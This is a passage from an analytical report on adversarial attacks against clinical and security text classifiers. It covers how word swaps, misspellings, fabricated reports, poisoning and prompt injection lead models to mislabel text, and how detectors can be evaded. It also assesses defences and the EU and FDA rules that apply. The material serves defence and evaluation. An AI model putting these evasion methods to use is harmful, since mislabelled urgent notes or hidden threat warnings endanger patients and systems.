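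The 77% is the lower of two success rates that Maulana and colleagues give for TextFooler against a BERT-type model, and their data are doubtful. The table shows what other success rates would do. The 36% is the rate that Mondal's results imply for BERT, and 15% is the top of the range that Morris and colleagues found after they set strict limits on changes of meaning:

| Attack success rate | Recall on the ward's 50 notes | Recall on all 1,000 notes |
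|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 15% | 83% | 97% |
| 36% | 63% | 96% |
| 77% | 23% | 94% |

Nobody has measured these rates on urgent hospital notes. But at every rate in the table, overall accuracy across the hospital stays above 94%, so it reveals little about what happens on the ward.

An ordinary audit might also overlook the problem. Suppose the hospital takes a random sample of 100 urgent notes and counts how many the classifier missed. It should find about two without the attack and about six with it. But even with the attack, nearly a third of such samples would contain four or fewer misses, and without it, a classifier with 98% recall would produce four or more about one time in seven. The hospital could easily attribute such a result to chance. Counting misses by ward would reveal the problem immediately.

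### Ordinary errors are more common

One objection is that ordinary errors may matter more than attacks. There is no documented attack on a clinical text classifier in use, whereas the Seattle model wrongly flagged 18.3% of Kentucky's non-reportable reports without an attacker. In the hospital example, the classifier misses 20 urgent notes out of 1,000 through ordinary error alone. Each note an attacker controls adds an average of about 0.75 missed notes (0.98 × 0.77), so attackers would have to control about 27 of the 1,000 notes to cause as many misses. If they control fewer, a hospital with a small budget may do better to improve the classifier's ordinary performance first.

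The objection is a good reason to set priorities this way, but accuracy on clean text is still not evidence of how a classifier performs under attack. In Raja and Tuwani's experiment, thirty chosen typos did more than four times as much damage as thirty random ones.

Attacks that work can also become more common as people copy them, and attackers can focus on the errors that matter most. The 20 notes that the classifier misses by accident probably include many minor cases, but someone who floods a security team with warnings may want to hide the one that describes their own break-in.

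In parts of security, the distinction between ordinary and adversarial errors hardly applies. Every phishing email, for example, comes from someone who wants to get it past the filter. So a test set of old phishing emails already contains attacks, but only those that senders used before the filter existed.

### Does it help that a person checks the output?

Human review may make a classifier's errors less serious, because a person who reads the nurse's note will see that it describes a fall, whatever label the classifier gave it. How much review helps depends on whether anyone reads the affected text, how much time they have, and whether the text contains enough information to expose the error.

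Often nobody reads the text. In the hospital example, the safety team sees only the notes that the classifier flags, so its review removes false alarms but can't recover missed notes. A random check would help a little. If staff reread 5% of the unflagged notes, the share of reports that British Columbia's registry picks at random for review, they would find about three of the 58 missed notes. Without an attack, they would find about one of the 20 missed notes.

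When people do review the output, they may trust it too much. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls this automation bias. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt. The hidden notes would cause the second kind of error, an error of omission, because the safety team would be waiting for a flag the software did not raise.

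According to the guidance, automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. If so, reviewers are least likely to catch a wrong label in urgent cases, where it is most dangerous. The guidance presents this as a general principle and doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many errors its staff would catch.

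False alarms may also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to all alarms after seeing many false ones. On the day of the flood, about six out of seven flags are false. The ten security professionals in Ranade and colleagues' experiment rejected 26% of genuine texts, though they couldn't look anything up. If the analysts in the example rejected true flags at that rate, they would accept only about 21 relevant items on the day of the flood, compared with 70 on an ordinary day. The experiment didn't test fatigue, so the real loss could be smaller or larger.

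Reading the text isn't always enough. Those professionals did no better than chance. A reviewer can recognise that an oddly worded note about a fall is truthful, but may not realise that a well-written report describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Human review is most useful when the reviewer has time and can consult a second source, and a flood of text takes away that time.

### Do attackers have the access they need?

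An attacker needs access to the text, which is easier to get than access to the model. Health care employees have the best access to both, and some of them commit fraud. Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over health care fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The case doesn't show that insiders would commit fraud by fooling a classifier.

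Limited access makes some attacks less likely to succeed. TextFooler needs the classifier's scores, so ward staff who learn only which of their notes reached the safety team would probably succeed with fewer than 77% of notes. Fatehi and colleagues' attack needed no queries, but its added words were easy to notice.

Chang and colleagues point out that attackers may also work together, which increases both their knowledge and their capabilities. They consider collaboration especially likely for insurers, which may have the strongest financial motive but usually have little access to a hospital's models. In the ward example, a single colleague who could run the classifier could find wording for everyone else to use.

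Criminals who break into a hospital's network may gain much more access. Chang and colleagues mention hospitals that still run outdated operating systems, and say intruders could use such weaknesses to shut down diagnostic systems or poison training data. But an intruder with that much control has simpler ways to do harm than misleading a text classifier.

The objection is strongest for a system whose input comes only from people with no motive to cheat, and weakest for threat feeds, reported emails and patient portals, which bring in text from outsiders by design.

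### How many failed attacks show that a model is robust?

A hospital might ask a supplier for evidence that its classifier resists attacks, and the supplier might cite an attack success rate of 0%. Gidatkar and colleagues report this rate for RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, against BERT-Attack. They give the model a perfect robustness score of 1.0 and describe it as completely resilient to the attack.

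The test used 20 texts. RoBERTa got 13 of them wrong before any attack, so the program skipped those, and the 0% rests on the remaining seven. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all seven fail is (1 − p)⁷. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^7=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/7}\approx 0.35$$

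Seven failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The same calculation shows how many failures in a row a stronger claim needs:

| Attacks, all of which fail | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The sample may be even smaller, because the paper gives RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack as 35% in one table and 20% in another. If the lower figure comes from the same 20 texts, there were only four attempts, and the upper bound is 53%. The 0% for Flan-T5, another model in the study, probably comes from seven attempts, since its accuracy was also 35%.

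BERT-Attack succeeded against BERT in all seven attempts and against RoBERTa in none of seven. Although the test was small, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally easy to fool, all seven successes would fall on BERT only once in 3,432 times. However, the difference could come from the task, because Gidatkar and colleagues say that they tested BERT on the sentiment of film reviews and RoBERTa on questions about Wikipedia articles.

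Their larger test gives a much firmer estimate. TextFooler fooled BERT on 45 of 48 texts, so the true success rate is at least about 85%, with the same 95% confidence. But BERT had classified only 48% of the texts correctly before the attack, about what random guessing would achieve on a task with two possible answers, so the result is weak evidence of how a properly trained classifier would perform under attack.

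The paper also misinterprets the number of queries. BERT-Attack made about 240 queries per attempt against RoBERTa, and Gidatkar and colleagues count these as effort needed to defend the model. They measure efficiency by dividing the robustness score by the number of queries. But the attacker makes the queries, so a model that takes more queries to attack gets a worse efficiency score.

Even 299 failed attempts would support a claim only about the attack the supplier tried, on texts like those in the test. An attacker with another method or more queries might still succeed. The supplier should therefore report which changes the attack could make, what the attacker knew about the model, and the model's accuracy before the attack. It should also report results separately for the labels where errors would do the most harm, because a bound on the average success rate, like clean accuracy, can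 hide a weak label.

Few suppliers could take such figures from published research. Of the health care AI studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 41.1% dealt with diagnosis from images and only about 2% with predicting disease risk. Eniolade cites a 2019 proposal to make adversarial testing a condition for using machine learning in health care. As he describes it, hospitals shouldn't use models that have had no such testing, but a model wouldn't have to withstand the strongest known attack.

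### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of evidence. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their output, including, where appropriate, through measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum figures for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and it is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers a doctor who writes notes as part of the job.

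These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, without which suppliers have little guidance on how much robustness is "appropriate".

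Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. A hospital that installs a classifier in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The EU can also limit the requirements for products covered by other safety laws that protect people equally well, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2027 as the Commission's deadline for adopting the details.

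Most security classifiers probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the amended Act, software is a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the 2024 text, components used solely for cybersecurity don't qualify.

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance on this question for software that helps health professionals make decisions. According to Innolitics' transcript, such software isn't a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

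- It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include discharge summaries.
- It gives a professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

A classifier that reads only notes usually meets the first two criteria, so whether it counts as a device depends on the others. The FDA still treats software as a device if it searches a patient's information for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, partly because the doctor probably won't have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance softened the rule that time-critical software automatically fails the third criterion, but that the FDA now considers time pressure and the degree of automation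 under the fourth.

These rules do not apply to billing software. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists programs that determine billing codes and programs that search insurance claims for fraud. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of its guide for developers, quotes the law that excludes administrative software for health facilities, including software for claims, billing and information about patient populations.

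| Classifier | Device under FDA rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ICD coding for bills | No | Administrative work |
| Fraud screening of insurance claims | No | Administrative work |
| Counting falls for hospital statistics | Probably not | Information about patient populations |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Yes | Specific and urgent output |
| Risk of return within 30 days | Depends | A doctor must be able to review the basis for the score |
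| Sorting patient messages | Depends | Routing by topic is office work, but an emergency alarm resembles the sepsis case |

The conclusions about falls, readmission and patient messages are inferences from the FDA's examples. A BERT-type model that displays only a risk score would probably fail the fourth criterion, because the doctor couldn't see what in the note produced the score.

The financial motive to mislead a classifier is strongest in billing, where the FDA has no role. False claims are still illegal, as the Medicare Advantage settlements show, but the device rules don't require anyone to test a coding model against misleading wording. The guidance contains no robustness test for software that counts as a device either, because it leaves all further requirements to other rules.

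Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers both sectors and describes the limits of common defences, but following it is voluntary. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. A hospital or security operations centre that adopts its terms still has to set its own limit on how often an attack may succeed.

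## What defences achieve and what they leave open

To keep attacks below a chosen limit, a hospital or security team can retrain its classifier, clean or screen input texts, or restrict the actions a single label can trigger. Researchers have mostly measured retraining and screening, usually on reviews and news articles.

The value of a defence test depends on the attacker it uses. The easiest test uses texts altered to fool an undefended model. A harder test reruns the attack program on the defended model, so it can find new weaknesses. In an adaptive test, the attacker also knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Eniolade cites 2017 work by Carlini and Wagner showing that many proposed defences failed against stronger attacks.

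### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model on altered texts that keep their correct labels. Madry and colleagues framed it in 2018 as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answer is), and A(x) is, as before, the set of versions of a text x that keep its correct label. The inner part is a search for the version of each text on which the model does worst. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions.

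Adversarial training teaches a model using attacks found by a search program, but no program can search every possible change to a text. If each word of a 20-word sentence has eight possible replacements, the sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion. TextFooler tries fewer than 200 of them on average, and the model learns only from those the program finds. Training on synonym swaps does not teach a model to ignore the word "breast" when someone adds it three times to a pathology report. Similarly, Moradi and Samwald recovered more than half of the performance lost to their attacks, but this was against the same attack methods they had used in training.

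Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, tested a variant of adversarial training on clinical text. Their BioBERT model sorted 3,140 medical notes into 18 specialties. They replaced several words at a time with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then trained the model on the altered notes that lowered its score for the correct specialty without changing its prediction. They also adjusted the model's scores according to how often each noun occurs in each specialty.

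| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with the defence | Attack success rate, ordinary training | Attack success rate, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 87.7% | – | – |
| TextFooler | 20.1% | 65.7% | 72.4% | 26.2% |
| TextBugger | 40.6% | 66.0% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 37.4% | 59.6% | 48.6% | 32.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 17.2% | 40.9% | 76.4% | 53.6% |

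TextFooler's success rate fell by almost two thirds, but BERT-Attack's fell by less than a third. TextFooler's replacements resemble the swaps in the training data more closely than BERT-Attack's. This fits the idea that the defence works best against familiar attacks, although misspellings also became less effective.

The attacks ran against the retrained model, but they could change at most 10% of the words, and nobody designed a new attack to defeat the defence. The paper is also unclear about its sample. It reports the same figures for ordinary training once as averages over three samples of 200 notes and once as results on 1,000 test notes, although a test set held only about 630.

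Most of the extra computation goes into generating the altered texts. In the same paper, TextFooler needed about 1,207 queries per note, and Zhang and colleagues' faster method needed 241. Making one altered copy of each of the 1.38 million reports in Kentucky's training data would therefore take about 1.7 billion runs of the model with TextFooler, or 330 million with the faster method. In *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the gain in robustness from adding altered copies to a set of film reviews levelled off when the set reached four to five times its original size.

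The altered texts used for training must also have the right labels. In Mondal's test, experts disagreed with the original label for more than a fifth of the medical sentences TextFooler had altered. If an attack replaces "hypertension" with "hypotension" and the training data keeps the original diagnosis, the model learns to ignore a clinically important difference.

### Cleaning the text

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes typing errors from its tests because spelling checkers can often filter them out. This reasoning is more plausible for film reviews than for clinical notes.

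A simple spelling corrector compares each unknown word with a dictionary and chooses the entry that needs the fewest changes. "Hypetension" becomes "hypertension" if one letter is added and "hypotension" if one is replaced, so the corrector has to guess from the context. A general dictionary might also turn "obs" into "jobs" and "Norvane" into "nirvana". A wrong digit in a CVE number or a drug dose usually produces another valid number, so a dictionary check won't catch it.

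A hospital can reduce the risk of spelling correction by using a medical dictionary and correcting only the copy that goes to the classifier, so staff still see the original. It can also exempt names, doses and identifiers from correction, but an attacker can then misspell those. Removing invisible characters, which Santagati used against the ATT&CK tools, is safer because readers never see them.

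Cleaning can also mean replacing rare words with common synonyms. FGWS does this and flags a text as a possible attack if the classifier's score then drops sharply. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues on news articles, its AUC was 0.91 against an attack that uses WordNet synonyms but only 0.72 against BAE, whose replacements come from BERT and need not be rare. In a clinical note, FGWS may replace the precise name of a disease with a less exact term.

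### Detecting replaced words

RTD-Guard looks for words that seem out of place. It uses part of ELECTRA, a transformer trained with two networks. One replaces about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the other, the discriminator, learns to spot the replacements. Word-swap attacks also replace words, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training.

The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement, and RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious ones. The classifier then scores the text with and without the masks. If c is the label of the unmasked text x, and xᵐ is the masked version, the detection score is

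$$S=\big(f_c(x)-f_c(x^m)\big)^2$$

The default limit on S, the square of the change in a label's score, is 0.09, so RTD-Guard flags a text when masking changes the score for its label by more than 0.3. In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier's label changed from "science and technology", with a score of 0.97, to "world", with 0.54. After masking, "science and technology" scored 0.96, which left at most 0.04 for "world". The score for "world" therefore fell by at least 0.5, so S was at least 0.25, well above the limit.

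Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard, a detector of altered texts, against four word-swap attacks on news, film reviews and restaurant reviews. When set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts, it detected between 96% and 100% of the altered ones. Processing 2,444 news texts took 35.3 seconds with RTD-Guard, 8.9 seconds with the classifier alone and 384.1 seconds with WDR, a detector that removes each word in turn.

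A 10% false-positive rate would be a burden where attacks are rare. If 5 of 1,000 notes are altered, the detector would flag those 5 and about 100 unaltered notes, so only one flag in 21 would be correct.

Clinical and security texts could produce even more false alarms. Zhu and colleagues say that the least natural words in an ordinary sentence are usually names, rare terms and connecting words, which don't carry its core meaning. But in a pathology report, a rare term such as "adenocarcinoma" may be the diagnosis, and masking it should change the score. In a patient's message that reads "worsening breathlessness at rest", masking five tokens would remove most or all of the text. A discriminator trained on medical text might do better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

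The altered texts came from an existing collection created by attacking an undefended BERT model, so the attacker couldn't adapt to RTD-Guard. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could choose only replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural. One of the four attacks already has strict limits on grammar and meaning, and RTD-Guard still found at least 96% of its texts, which suggests that fluent wording alone wouldn't evade the detector. Attackers can also make detectors unreliable by adding words that trigger false alarms on correctly classified texts. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) used this method to lower the accuracy of three detectors by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and dataset.

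### What a guarantee covers

Certified robustness goes further than counting failed attacks and aims to prove that no text in a defined set can change the label. For word swaps, the set S(x) contains every text that someone can make from x by replacing any of its words with entries from a fixed synonym list. The guarantee is

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in S(x)$$

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, derive a limit on how far swaps can move a network's outputs. If a set of swaps changes the numbers that encode the words by δ, then for each output Fᵢ

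$$\big|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\big|\;\le\;\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

M contains upper limits on how steeply the output can change with each input number, and T contains upper limits on how fast that steepness can change. Training penalises large values of both, which tightens these limits.

The nurse's note had a gap of 2.2 between its two raw scores. If the calculation shows that no allowed swaps can move either score by more than 1.0, the gap stays at 0.2 or more, so the label cannot change and there is no need to test each version. If the calculated limit were 1.2 for each score, the label would not be guaranteed, even if no real synonym could move the scores that far.

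Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT on film reviews and on questions from Yahoo! Answers with ten possible topics. They used a CNN and a BiLSTM and ran three attacks on each defended model. Their accuracy under attack counts only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. The last column of the table multiplies it by clean accuracy to estimate the share of all texts that the model still gets right:

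| Model and task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, S-GBT | Lowest accuracy under attack, S-GBT | Estimated share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, film reviews | 89.7% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 64% |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 89.1% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 76% |
| CNN, Yahoo! topics | 72.6% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! topics | 74.7% | 66.4% | 87.5% | 58% |

Ordinary training left no more than 12.2% accuracy under any of the attacks, so the improvement is large. But clean accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points in three of the four cases. It is less clear that S-GBT beats GBM, an earlier method that limits only steepness. The paper's largest claimed gain is on the Yahoo! task, where the CNN scored 90.7% under one attack with S-GBT and 67.3% with GBM. If both figures count only texts the CNN classified correctly before the attack, it classified about 57% of all texts correctly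 under attack with S-GBT and 49% with GBM. But the figures for older defences may count all texts, since their accuracy under attack is lower than their clean accuracy in every row. GBM would then be ahead, with 67% against 57%.

The paper reports the 90.7% as "certified robust accuracy", but that figure comes from running an attack on 1,000 texts. A certified figure would count the texts for which the calculation rules out any change of label. The attacks also took their synonyms from sources other than the defence's list, which has up to eight neighbouring words for each word.

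For clinical text, the quality of the synonym list is a serious problem. If the list omits "dyspnoea" as a synonym for "breathlessness", the guarantee doesn't cover that swap. If it includes "hypotension" as a synonym for "hypertension", the guarantee requires the model to give both the same label, which is wrong for a diagnosis. S-GBT also doesn't cover added or deleted words, and Bouri and colleagues derived it only for CNNs and LSTMs, so it doesn't apply to BERT-type models as it stands.

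A guarantee of this kind can't protect against fabricated reports, because it only covers rewordings of a given text. If the classifier labels an invented Norvane bulletin "urgent", the guarantee means that it will label reworded versions "urgent" too.

### Removing the dominant direction

PuRe, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, changes the lists of numbers that a transformer's last layer produces for the tokens. These lists often share a strong common direction. PuRe finds that direction, v₁, and subtracts each token's component along it:

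$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

X is the table of all the token lists. If two tokens had the lists (5, 1) and (5, −1), the dominant direction would be (1, 0), and subtracting it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the difference between the tokens would remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that very common words cluster around the dominant direction and that attackers can exploit this pattern. After the subtraction, PuRe combines the lists into one for the whole text, and the model is then fine-tuned as usual, without any altered texts.

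On sentences from film reviews, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 6.3% to 30.4%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. TextFooler still succeeded on two thirds of the sentences that the defended model had classified correctly before the attack. Two forms of adversarial training that alter the numbers that represent words in the model, instead of the words themselves, reached only 12.6% and 10.8% under the same attack. PuRe did better at separating subjective from objective sentences, raising accuracy under attack from 25.3% to 67.9%.

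PuRe helped Qwen2.5, a more recent text-generating model, much less. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing the five strongest directions raised it only to 13.7%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues reran the attacks on the defended models, but no attack was designed to defeat PuRe, and none of the texts were clinical or about security. A classifier with 599 possible histology labels might lose more information under PuRe than one that only separates good reviews from bad ones.

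### Checking a note against other data

A patient's record usually contains data that the author of a note can't easily change, such as laboratory results. In *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) use such data to look for altered summaries. They check whether the features a model extracts from the text are consistent with those from other kinds of data. This defence, made for clinical text, doesn't depend on spotting odd words.

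A hospital could compare a patient's measurements with the facts in a note or with the label the classifier gives the note, and the two comparisons catch different attacks. If a note says that a patient has diabetes but her blood sugar has always been normal without treatment, the conflict suggests a false entry or a mistake. If a note says "progressive dyspnoea at rest" and the classifier labels it routine, the note's facts may agree with a low oxygen reading, and only comparing that reading with the label would reveal the error.

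Combining both kinds of data in one model isn't enough to protect it. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, which deals with sources such as cameras and laser sensors, reports that standard models that combine sources are vulnerable when an attacker alters just one. Its proposed defence therefore uses the consistency between sources.

Checking a note against laboratory results leaves gaps. A fall may leave no trace in the results, and a patient who writes from home may have no recent results at all. Early disease can coexist with normal values, so some accurate notes would fail the check. An attacker who can change both the note and the results can make them agree.

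### Second sources and provenance

The equivalent check for a threat report is to consult a second source. A team warned about a flaw in the Norvane gateway could look for a bulletin from the manufacturer or test its own gateway. Either could expose a fabricated report.

The second source must be independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a false claim into any one source. The chance of getting it into two independent sources is 1%. But if the second source copies from the first half the time, the chance is 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10), or 5.5%. Ten websites that repeat one post therefore provide little more evidence than the post itself.

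Waiting for confirmation also takes time, so a strict rule would lose much of the early warning that tweets can give. A team could investigate an unconfirmed report at once but require confirmation before blocking traffic or shutting down a machine. The rule doesn't help when the relevance filter misses a genuine bulletin, because nobody will look for a second source.

Recording provenance means storing where each text came from, who changed it and when, and which later facts or labels depend on it. An analyst with this record could trace the false claim about the SolarWinds hack in Ranade and colleagues' database, check it and delete everything else from the same source. In a hospital, the record would show that a doctor added a diagnosis a year after the visit. However, provenance can't prove that a text is true. A digital signature can show that the maker of the Norvane gateway wrote a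 bulletin, but the maker may still have understated the flaw.

### Limiting what one label can do

A classifier can also abstain when its score is low and pass the text to a person. Many attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the wrong label with a modest score. In three examples from Zhu and colleagues, the correct labels scored 0.97 to 0.99 before the attack, and the wrong labels scored 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72 after it. A rule that sent every text scoring below 0.90 to a person would have caught all three.

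An adaptive attacker would keep changing the text until the wrong label scored above 0.90. This should take more changes and more queries, so the rule makes an attack harder but not impossible. Abstaining also takes up staff time, and SEER's research model abstained on at least one field in most reports. Abstention is a poor defence against fabricated texts, since a convincing fake can score as highly as a genuine warning.

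A security team can protect its retraining data by limiting how many texts come from one source and asking analysts to confirm that a threat exists, not merely that the text looks real. It can also test each retrained model on a fixed set of reliably labelled examples and keep the old model if the new one does worse. In Shafee and colleagues' poisoning experiment, a team that rejected any drop in F1 of more than one point would have stopped at the second of the seven rounds. This test could still miss a backdoor or an attack that hides warnings about a single product.

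The last safeguard is to prevent any serious action from depending on one label. A label could still move an alert up the queue, but closing a case or disconnecting a machine would require confirmation from a person or an independent signal. If 5% of 3,000 daily alerts called for such an action, checking them at one minute each would take two and a half hours, compared with 50 hours for all of them. The rule must also cover texts that nobody reads, because leaving a rejected report unread is an automatic action too. Regularly checking a sample of rejected texts would help show how many cases the classifier misses.

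Restricting an LLM to a fixed list of labels, with no power to run commands, is especially useful against prompt injection, which RTD-Guard leaves to future work. A sentence planted in a bulletin can still produce a wrong label, but it can't directly close a case or change a system.

The entries for the system measures follow from how the attacks work and don't come from experiments:

| Defence | Character edits | Word swaps | Fabrication | Poisoning | Prompt injection |
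|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Mainly kinds used in training | Mainly kinds used in training | No | No | Untested |
| Spelling correction | Often, but unsafe for names and numbers | No | No | No | No |
| RTD-Guard | Untested | Yes, in news and reviews | No | Untested | Untested |
| Synonym guarantee | No | Only swaps on its list | No | No | No |
| PuRe | Partly | Partly | No | Untested | Untested |
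| Check against patient data | If the label conflicts with the data | If the label conflicts with the data | If the invented facts conflict with the data | If a wrong label conflicts with the data | If the label conflicts with the data |
| Second source | No | No | Yes, if independent | Keeps some false texts out | No |
| Provenance | Reveals later edits | Reveals later edits | Helps trace the source | Helps remove false examples | Helps trace the source |
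| Abstaining | If the score is low | If the score is low | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Guarded retraining data | No | No | Keeps some fakes out of training | Partly, but weak against backdoors | No |
| No serious action on one label | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
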